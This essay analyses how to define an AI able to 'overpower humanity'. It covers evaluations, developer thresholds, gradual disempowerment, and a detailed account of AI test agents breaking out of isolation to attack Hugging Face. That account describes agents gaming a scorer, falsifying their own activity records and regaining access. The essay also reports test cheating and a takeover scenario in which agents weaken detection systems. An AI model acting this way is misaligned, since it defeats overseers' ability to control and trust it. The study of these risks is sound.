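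Forecasters with the same beliefs can appear to disagree if they are asked differently worded questions. For example, a forecaster might give a 2% chance to extinction caused by an uncontrollable AI, 3% to permanent but comfortable rule by such an AI, and 10% to an AI that people eventually remove at extreme cost, and think that only one of these can happen. She should then answer 2% when asked about existential catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, 5% when asked the first AI Impacts question, and 15% when asked about loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it.

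None of these numbers is her estimate of the chance that someone will build an AI able to overpower humanity. That chance could be higher than 5%, because such an AI might never use its ability. So the surveys are not direct evidence of how many researchers expect an existential danger in this sense.

### Five cases

**Biased lending.** A bank's AI refuses mortgages to people from poor districts who would have repaid them. Some of the harm may last for generations, because a family that can't buy a house has less to leave its children. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the large-scale risks described in 86 academic papers into 13 categories and lists discrimination separately from loss of control. The overpowering definition also separates the two. Like the biased hiring tool, this AI is not an existential danger even if every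 bank uses it, because people can still withdraw it.

**Mass job loss.** If AI replaced a third of all workers within ten years and governments failed to help them, the result could be a worse disaster than many wars. World output fell by about 15% in the first three years of the Great Depression, and Stix and colleagues estimate that a similar fall today would cost $16.7 trillion in a year. But the AI need not be resisting anyone. Employers would have chosen it because it was cheaper, and governments could tax it, restrict it or share the profits. This might be as hard politically as giving up coal, but that wouldn't make the AI an existential danger.

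**A pandemic that people engineer with AI help.** A terrorist group asks an AI how to make a virus more contagious, follows its advice and kills a billion people. Senate Bill 53 covers this kind of risk because the AI gave expert help with a biological weapon. Under the overpowering definition, however, the AI isn't an existential danger, because the terrorists used it as a tool to impose their own will and its developer could still switch it off. That would be true even if the virus killed everyone, although killing everyone would be an existential catastrophe.

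The answer may change if the AI is using the terrorists. In one of the Playbook's scenarios, an AI copies itself to data centres around the world and then manipulates terrorist groups into making the weapons. The virus and the death toll could be the same in both cases, so investigators would have to find out whose plan it was and whether the survivors could still get rid of the AI.

**A week-long blackout caused by an AI.** An AI that manages a power grid cuts off a city and locks out the engineers, who need a week to replace its software. Stix and colleagues value lost electricity at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour. At the lower figure, a week without power would cross their $1.4 billion threshold in any city that normally uses about 830 megawatts, so this could easily be a Bounded loss of control. People on ventilators might die, and residents might never fully trust the grid again. But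 the engineers did replace the software, so the blackout itself shows only that the AI could resist them for a week.

A blackout caused by an AI might still be evidence of something worse. If the AI had withstood the best engineers in the country and failed only because of a lucky mistake, a slightly better version might succeed. How the engineers ended the blackout matters more than how long it lasted. If the power stayed off for a month because spare parts were slow to arrive, the city would suffer more, but the blackout would be weaker evidence of the AI's strength.

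The AI that ran the world's electricity grids, and could keep control of them against all opposition, is an example of **an AI that nobody can dislodge and that has killed no one**. Of the five cases, only this one qualifies as an existential danger without further assumptions. It also meets the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, because regaining control is impossible. Yet a classification based on cost might miss it, and one based on deaths would miss it too.

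### Why the number of deaths doesn't decide

Something that people could easily stop can still kill many people. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and governments could end nearly all of those deaths by banning cars. If an AI product killed as many people every year and remained popular, it would be a terrible product, but it would still be under human control.

Even a much larger number of deaths may leave people able to recover. On Stix and colleagues' assumptions, the lethal virus in the Playbook would kill between 2 billion and 2.8 billion people and leave more than five billion alive. If the survivors could find and destroy the AI that released the virus, they would keep the power to decide what happened next. The AI that can't be dislodged has killed nobody, but it has taken that power from all eight billion people alive and everyone born after them.

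Deaths matter to the definition because extinction is irreversible and because killing people can weaken humanity's resistance. An AI that couldn't defeat eight billion people might defeat the last ten thousand, especially if it had killed the engineers first. If the same number of deaths were spread evenly across the world, enough engineers might survive to stop it.

The definition ranks an AI that could overpower humanity but has hurt nobody as more serious than one that killed a billion people and was then destroyed. Anyone who lost their family to the second AI could reasonably find that grotesque. The ranking makes sense only as a judgment of whether humanity could still put things right, not of how much people have suffered. A government with a limited budget might well spend more on preventing a likely pandemic than on guarding against an AI that nobody may ever build.

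## Whether anyone could tell that an AI has this ability

A government that wanted to guard against an AI able to overpower humanity would first have to find out whether one existed. The most direct test would be to let an AI try to take over the world while everyone did their best to stop it, but if the AI won, nobody could act on the result.

One failed attempt would be weak evidence that an AI lacks the ability to overpower humanity. The graded version of the definition concerns the AI's chance of success against the best available defence, and an AI with quite a high chance could still fail once. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%, testers would have to watch the AI fail about 300 times in a row, because an AI with a 1% chance would do that only about 5% of the time. They would also have to be sure that it was trying, since an AI that expected a better opportunity later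 might lose on purpose.

Testing an AI in a simulation is safer, but the ability to overpower humanity depends on the AI's opponents as well as on the AI. In the data centre example, the AI's chance of taking permanent control fell from 50% to zero once people could cut the electricity, even though the AI hadn't changed. So a score that describes only the AI can't be enough to determine whether it could overpower humanity. An AI that was too weak in January might also be strong enough by December if governments put it in charge of power stations and weapons in the meantime.

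### Testing the parts

Evaluators measure abilities that an AI would probably need to overpower humanity, such as working for a long time without help, breaking into computers, copying itself and persuading people. They then have to infer from the results whether the AI could combine these abilities to do so.

The argument is strongest when an AI lacks a necessary ability. If an AI loses track of what it is doing after an hour, it can't carry out a plan that takes months, at least without human help. But a missing ability is reassuring only if every route to power requires it. Critch and Krueger thought that any one of several capacities might be enough, so an AI that is very bad at hacking might still succeed by manipulating whole nations.

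Finding that an AI has every part is weaker evidence, because much depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a plan has five steps and the AI succeeds at each step in 80% of tests. If attempts are independent, its chance of completing the plan is about 33% (0.8⁵) with one attempt at each step and about 96% with up to three. Whether it gets more than one attempt depends on whether people notice the first failure and respond, which tests of the separate steps don't measure.

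### How much AI can do without help

METR, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known measurement of how much AI can do alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing tasks that took experts that long, regardless of how long the model itself took. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

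AI models then began to outgrow the tasks. To measure a model's horizon accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI developer Anthropic released in February 2026, could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks behind its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

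METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, AI would about 20 months later be able to finish tasks that take a person a year.

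An AI that could do a year's work alone could pursue a long plan without anyone's help, which is one part of overpowering humanity. But a 50% chance of success is a low standard, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that the measurement covers only software tasks and doesn't show that an AI is reliable. An AI may not need to be reliable if it can try again unnoticed, but it does if its first mistake would alert its opponents.

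METR's tasks are lenient in this respect, because very few of them punish mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which also includes the absence of other agents to coordinate or compete with. That absence matters most for the overpowering definition, because people could adapt their defences to what an AI does. Repairing a large program for a week is hard, but it doesn't test an AI against opponents who adapt.

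The November update also included work that requires judgment. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by automatically checking its answers, but this is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. An AI trying to overpower humanity might have to decide which government minister to deceive first, and that decision is presumably hard to check in the same way.

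In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the tasks AI can handle there are far shorter and that the gap between forecasts and practice is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail, so his finding may not hold there. Even if it does, an AI that does poorly at ordinary office work may still do well at hacking, where it can often check for itself whether it has got in.

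Results also depend on the equipment that testers provide. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which removed its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model itself had not changed. Anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to test the AI with the best equipment it could get, including any it could build or steal.

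AI models can also cheat on tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks ruled out, and its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Such attempts make software skill harder to measure, but they may be the most informative part of the test for someone applying the overpowering definition, because an AI trying to impose its will on people would have to get round their rules.

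### Hacking, copying and persuasion

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in part of Google's web browser. These results are relevant to whether an AI could seize the computers it needed. But the tests are narrow, and the company that makes a browser can fix a flaw after learning about it.

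Simulated network attacks, such as those the UK AI Security Institute runs, are closer to a real break-in because the AI has to combine many steps. They still leave out most of what people could do in response. A score on an undefended network shows how far an AI could get before anyone noticed, but to overpower humanity, it would also have to win after people noticed.

The institute also evaluates the skills an AI would need to copy itself, which bear on whether it could survive an attempt to switch it off. To survive for long, though, the copies would need computers that people couldn't find or wouldn't shut down. One copy on such a computer might be enough, even if a thousand others were lost within a week.

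Experiments on persuasion are similarly limited. If an AI beat expert human persuaders at changing people's minds about a tax or getting them to donate to a charity, that would be good evidence that it could recruit some helpers, but much weaker evidence that it could keep persuading people who knew its goal and had been told to ignore it. Testing this would require volunteers with something important to protect, and testers couldn't ethically let the AI ruin the volunteers or threaten their families.

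### The thresholds developers use

AI developers use some of these measurements to set thresholds for taking stronger precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, an AI can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users.

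An AI at the Critical level might help someone cause a disaster, but it need not be able to overpower humanity. It could attack a bank's computers and still run on machines that its developer can turn off. Conversely, an AI that relied on persuasion could be an existential danger without reaching this level.

Google DeepMind has thresholds for AI that could undermine human control, and Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic's threshold is reached when its AI helps it make two years of progress in one year. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. None of the three developers defines a threshold as the ability to overpower humanity.

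Even Anthropic's threshold, which concerns only how fast one company is working, is hard to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it gave METR 11 weeks to investigate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that includes the threshold. METR also attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If AI gets credit for 80% of the extra year of progress, it turned one year of progress into about 1.8 years, just below the threshold.

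Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who wasn't on the team for this report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

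The report is also evidence about how soon AI might acquire other abilities. METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, and human researchers were still directing the work. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the speed-up in Anthropic's development came from models it hadn't released, so tests of public models may miss the most capable AI. If progress doubles in speed, a safety assessment will stay valid for about six months instead of a year.

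### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. It had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

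Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand the messages' significance in early July |
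| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found signs of a serious intrusion | OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
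| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to suspect its own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and began repairs |
| July 25 | OpenAI was still investigating | It stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The first condition of the overpowering definition is that an AI can impose its will. The agents did pursue a goal OpenAI hadn't chosen, which was to trick the automated scorer that would grade their tests. Some of their tasks had been made impossible by mistake, so the agents could pass those only by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

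However, the agents didn't find the general-purpose cheat they wanted during the period the investigators studied. They had worked out the answers within hours but didn't submit them, because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to get round a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't included. The attack is evidence of persistence and teamwork, but little evidence of the strategic judgment needed to defeat humanity.

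The attack clearly fails the second condition, that the AI can do this to humanity as a whole. The agents got into parts of two companies' systems and made limited use of a few other organisations' services. The attack would fall in the lowest class on the Loss of Control Playbook's cost scale unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion.

The third condition is that the AI succeeds even if people resist. Nobody resisted these agents for most of the time, because nobody had understood what they were doing. Once people understood, they resisted effectively. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its investigators used AI to reconstruct about 17,600 events. They ran a freely available Chinese model on their own computers because they had found that the safety rules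 on some providers' models didn't distinguish investigators from attackers, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts.

People also had some luck. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. The attack might have gone further if the agents had kept running, so the outcome doesn't show how well Hugging Face would do against them without that luck.

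Finally, the result has to be permanent. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The agents had copied private information, which nobody can undo, but that didn't give them lasting control of anything. OpenAI had more trouble undoing the damage to its own systems. On July 19, agents based on a different model regained high-level access to an internal service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then shut down the agents' accounts and rebuilt the systems they had reached.

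The agents therefore partly met one condition and did not meet the other three. They acted against their developer's wishes, but people detected them, stopped them and repaired the systems.

### Two ways to read the attack

Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the attack a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with cases from six months earlier, in which single agents cheated by changing a test or looking up the answers. Compared with those cases, she writes, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest.

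Cotra describes how another jump of this size could lead to a takeover. In her scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They recruit the more capable models that the company develops next, and gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the company's systems, which would allow the agents to seize power. In August 2026, Cotra thought AI would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

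The attack also gives some reason to doubt that people would notice the first step. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified some of their own activity. The falsifications they saw were small tests meant to fool the scorer. But people relied on the same records to learn what had happened, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Agents trying to fool people might have been much harder to catch.

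METR had also documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against users' intentions, escaping from test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Other people think the AI was trying too hard to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator might just have been useful for completing the task. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on computers with no connection to the internet or to one another. If better precautions would have prevented the incident, it may be stronger evidence of bad security than of powerful AI.

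The agents' motives matter less here than in other debates, because an AI that permanently took over the world's computers to pass a test would still have overpowered humanity. A better reason for doubt is that Cotra's comparison mostly concerns what agents are inclined to do. She lists scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and says separately that she expects the agents' capabilities to advance very quickly. An AI could reach the maximum on all four and still be unable to stop people from defeating it by cutting its power.

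Acting without permission is very different from defeating an opponent that is united and paying attention. A teenager who takes the family car has shown that his parents can't always control him, but not that he could hold off the police, the army and every other driver. Unlike a teenager, though, AI might get twice as strong every few months. So even if the agents of July 2026 were far from being able to overpower humanity, we can't infer much from that about how long their successors will take to gain that ability.

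How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if AI were not going to be able to overpower humanity. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will have this ability within five years, and that an attack like this is three times as likely if that is going to happen as if it isn't. The attack should raise her estimate to about 3%. Someone who accepts the same ratio but started at 30% should move to about 56%. Because their estimates still differ, the two could agree completely about what happened in July and disagree about what to do next.

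More evidence could bring them closer together. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved, and they didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models after serious incidents. Those experts could then put similar agents in a sealed copy of a company's network, with a team of defenders who know the agents are there, and see how long the agents last. This would test the agents against only one team on one network, but the team would be actively trying to stop them.

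## Dangers the definition misses

Pitting AI agents against a team of defenders would show how well the agents do in a fight. But people could also lose their influence over the future without a fight, and then neither the defenders nor a definition based on overpowering humanity would help much.

### How people could lose influence without a contest

The best-known account of such a loss is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The other, which may matter more, is that these systems can't work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

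In the American economy, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Because people do most of the earning and buying, companies do well by making things people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic and left people free to do other work. An AI that did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply would leave people much less other work to do. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Students would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would speed up the change.

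People might still get richer. Suppose they own 90% of the world's wealth and AI-run companies own the rest. People spend some of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the companies reinvest everything and grow by 10%. After 50 years, people are more than 11 times as rich but own only 47% of the total, and after 100 years they own 8%. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

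Culture has depended on people to carry its ideas. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that live in human hosts, some helping their hosts and others exploiting them. A very destructive ideology used to limit its own spread, because communities that adopted it tended to fail. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading however much it hurt people. In a milder outcome, human culture would resemble many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but which have little influence within modern states.

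Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue instead of taxing their people can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less reason to listen to anyone else. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it would no longer have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for them or voters to understand.

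These systems may correct each other, as when a government regulates an industry, but an industry can also influence the government. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to sway both governments and public opinion. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

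None of this requires an AI to seek power, and each system may do exactly what its owner asks. The overpowering definition doesn't apply, because no AI is imposing its will. Yet Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be effectively irreversible and might even end in extinction. They quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result. That is one researcher's judgment, and most people who find the mechanism plausible would probably give a lower number.

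### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another way a catastrophe could happen without a contest. On the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event. Ord defines a catastrophe this way, as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in ...". On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms slowly weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a serious problem.

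Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories design deadlier germs. Surveillance has worn away people's trust in their governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they are worse than their sum because each damages the institutions people need to deal with all of them.

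Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 on some scale, and that every year AI-related harms lower this limit by 3 while repairs raise it by 1. A shock of size 60 would be survivable for the first 20 years and fatal after that. An investigator who studied only the shock would miss most of the cause, and testing each AI separately would reveal none that could have overpowered humanity.

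The hypothesis requires repairs to be too slow to keep up with the harms. In the example above, if repairs raised the limit by 3 a year instead of 1, the harms would never add up to a collapse. The collapse also has to be permanent, which is harder to establish than the collapse itself. People have rebuilt after plagues, famines and world wars, and new dark ages wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. A society that had lost its power grid and its trust in government would be in terrible trouble, but it might recover within two generations.

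### Control that nobody gains

Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. A court flooded with fake evidence made with AI may no longer be able to work out who is guilty, even though no AI is deciding its cases.

Something similar could happen to a whole civilisation that relied on a few AI suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses by late 2025. People in thousands of organisations used to make different mistakes for unrelated reasons. If those organisations all consult similar models, they may make the same mistake at once, leaving nobody able to notice or help.

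AI can also change which goals people have. In a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the site's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed, so turning off an algorithm doesn't necessarily undo its effects. But people's attitudes can shift again for other reasons, and a change of opinion among users of one website is very far from humanity losing its ability to choose.

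Chin and colleagues stress that people lose control of things all the time and that this need not end in catastrophe. People miss trains, governments lose elections and societies suffer epidemics. Their concept of loss of control is therefore useful for finding weak points, but it is far too broad to replace the overpowering definition, which has to distinguish such losses from the end of human self-government.

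### A few people with obedient machines

AI could also help a small group of people rule everyone else. Suppose ten officials command an army of robots that obeys only them and shuts down unless one of them renews its authorisation every morning. The rest of humanity fights back with everything it has and loses. If the officials and their chosen successors can stay in power forever, the result is an inescapable dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

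The robots still don't meet the overpowering definition. They are carrying out the officials' will, and they couldn't defeat all of humanity acting together, because that would include the officials, who could stop the robots by doing nothing.

Without the daily authorisation, the robots might be able to defeat the officials too, in which case they would meet the definition even while they obeyed. The army therefore falls outside the definition because of a safeguard that protects only the ten officials who control it, not the other eight billion people.

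Past dictators always needed human helpers, at least to staff the security services, and those helpers could turn on them. AI might remove that need. AI might also concentrate power without a coup. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the post that defended handing control to aligned AI, argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to whoever owned capital, and the state would have less reason to look after anyone else. A few owners, executives and officials could end up in charge even if none of them set out to seize power. The post's guess is that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite researchers having solved technical alignment.

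In the comments, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author doubts that the people nominally in charge would keep their power, and gives the example of Britain's tax authority. It still collects revenue in the name of the King, though the monarch has lost almost all of the say he once had in it. Another commenter replies that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered him. If that reading is right, the example suggests that AI would take power from rulers in a contest, which is closer to what the overpowering definition describes.

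### Whether people would respond in time

The same post asks why people couldn't deal with gradual disempowerment as it happened. A sudden takeover might be over before anyone could react, so people have to prepare for it. A slow loss of influence would give them years to study the problem, with help from better AI than they have now. They would also have a strong incentive to solve it if they were all about to lose everything.

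The author thinks people would also still have the means. They could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax the AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. In the example where people's share of the world's wealth fell from 90% to 8%, their share would stay at 90% if their investments grew as fast as the AI-run companies.

The paper replies that these defences rest on a state that protects property and collects taxes fairly, and the state too might stop serving people. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but in an economy without wages she might starve. It also expresses doubt that leaders would act in time. A leader might accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI does as it pleases afterwards. Once some leaders take such deals, the others have to compete with them.

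Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies also push back. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Expectations of powerful AI could similarly cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

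This is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness, but it isn't very comforting, because the alternative Jedlička expects may include major social conflict. The criticism is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the process may weaken the means of correcting it. Governments with AI surveillance could prevent protests, unions would have little leverage once companies could replace their members, and people would get their information about all this from AI.

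A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale for human agency on which 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence. Call the level h, and suppose AI takes away 0.03 a year. People push back harder when they have lost more, but they can push only with the influence they still have. The yearly change is then:

0.16 × h × (1 − h) − 0.03

People's influence, h, falls from 1 to 0.75 and stops there, because at that point people regain as much each year as they lose. That is roughly what the critics expect. But people can regain at most 0.04 a year, when h is one half. If AI becomes more competitive and takes away 0.05 a year, people can't regain influence as fast as they lose it, and h falls from 0.75 to 0.25 in about 40 years.

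Suppose the pressure then drops back to 0.03. If it drops after 30 years, people still have 0.39 of their influence and recover to 0.75. If it drops after 45 years, they have only about 0.1 left and lose the rest. The point of no return is 0.25, and nothing dramatic happens when they pass it.

The numbers are invented, so the model can't show which outcome is likely. It does show that a gradual process isn't necessarily safe. People have to act while they still have enough influence to succeed, and they may not know how much is enough. In the model, a society at 0.3 can recover once the pressure eases and a society at 0.2 can't, though a visitor might not notice the difference.

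### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence in each system:

- in the economy, AI's share of output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision
- in culture, how much widely consumed material people create, and how many people have close relationships with AI
- in politics, how complicated laws have become, how much AI does in courts and security services, and whether voting still changes what governments do

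Some of these measures would be easier to interpret than others. Labour's share of American output has been so steady that a lasting fall to 40% would be hard to miss. But the share of films made by people could stay high even if AI decided which ones anyone saw. Laws were getting more complicated long before lawyers used AI, so a further increase might not be due to AI. Heitzig and Potham's measure of how many goals people can achieve is more direct, but a good score now wouldn't show that people could defend that ability later.

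Measuring gradual disempowerment is especially urgent in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that officers might not notice a series of small losses of control until they had ceded authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems and suggests tracking the same organisations over time, or forecasting from trends, to detect it earlier. An inspector who visited only once could find a human in every required position and not notice that those humans had stopped disagreeing with the machine.

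*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of the larger process by studying patterns of disempowerment in people's conversations with language models. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Those teams could drive out people who work alone by producing work that is cheaper or better in other ways, even if it reflects human values less well. Important work might then drift away from what people value even while every team still included a person.

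Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments protect people's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind others. They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems, though this only works if people can trust the delegates.

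*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* has a more specific idea for the economy. The state would give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People's income would then not require a new government decision each year, though it would still depend on the government not changing the law.

Chin and colleagues use banking regulation as a model for regulating AI. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have sorted the world's most important banks into five groups and required larger reserves from banks whose failure would do more damage. They keep the top group empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Governments could similarly impose stricter duties on an AI company as more of society came to rely on it. This would help most against shared failures and the concentration of power. It would help less against gradual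 disempowerment, which could happen as easily with many small AI companies as with a few big ones.

### Ways to repair the definition

One way to fix the definition is to treat all the AI systems in an economy as a single AI, which Critch and Krueger's broad use of the term allows. This helps when no single system is to blame, but a collection of systems with different goals has no single will to impose on humanity.

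The collection might also remain stoppable until very late. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, until they no longer have any business reason to keep people well. The people in the scenario never agree on when to slow down. Early on, they could presumably have stopped the companies if they had all agreed to, so the enlarged definition wouldn't have applied while applying it could still have helped.

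A more radical fix is to drop the word "will" and ask only whether people can stop or undo what AI does to the world. This definition might include too much. To test it, we can ask whether it would include an AI with effects similar to those of climate change or dependence on electricity.

If an AI raised the sea level for a thousand years, people might be unable to undo the damage, but most of them could move inland and go on governing themselves. Electricity is unstoppable in the sense that hospitals, water supplies and food distribution all need it, and cutting it off everywhere would kill huge numbers of people. Yet people still decide how to generate it, who gets it and what to use it for. So as well as "unstoppable", the revised definition has to require that people permanently lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

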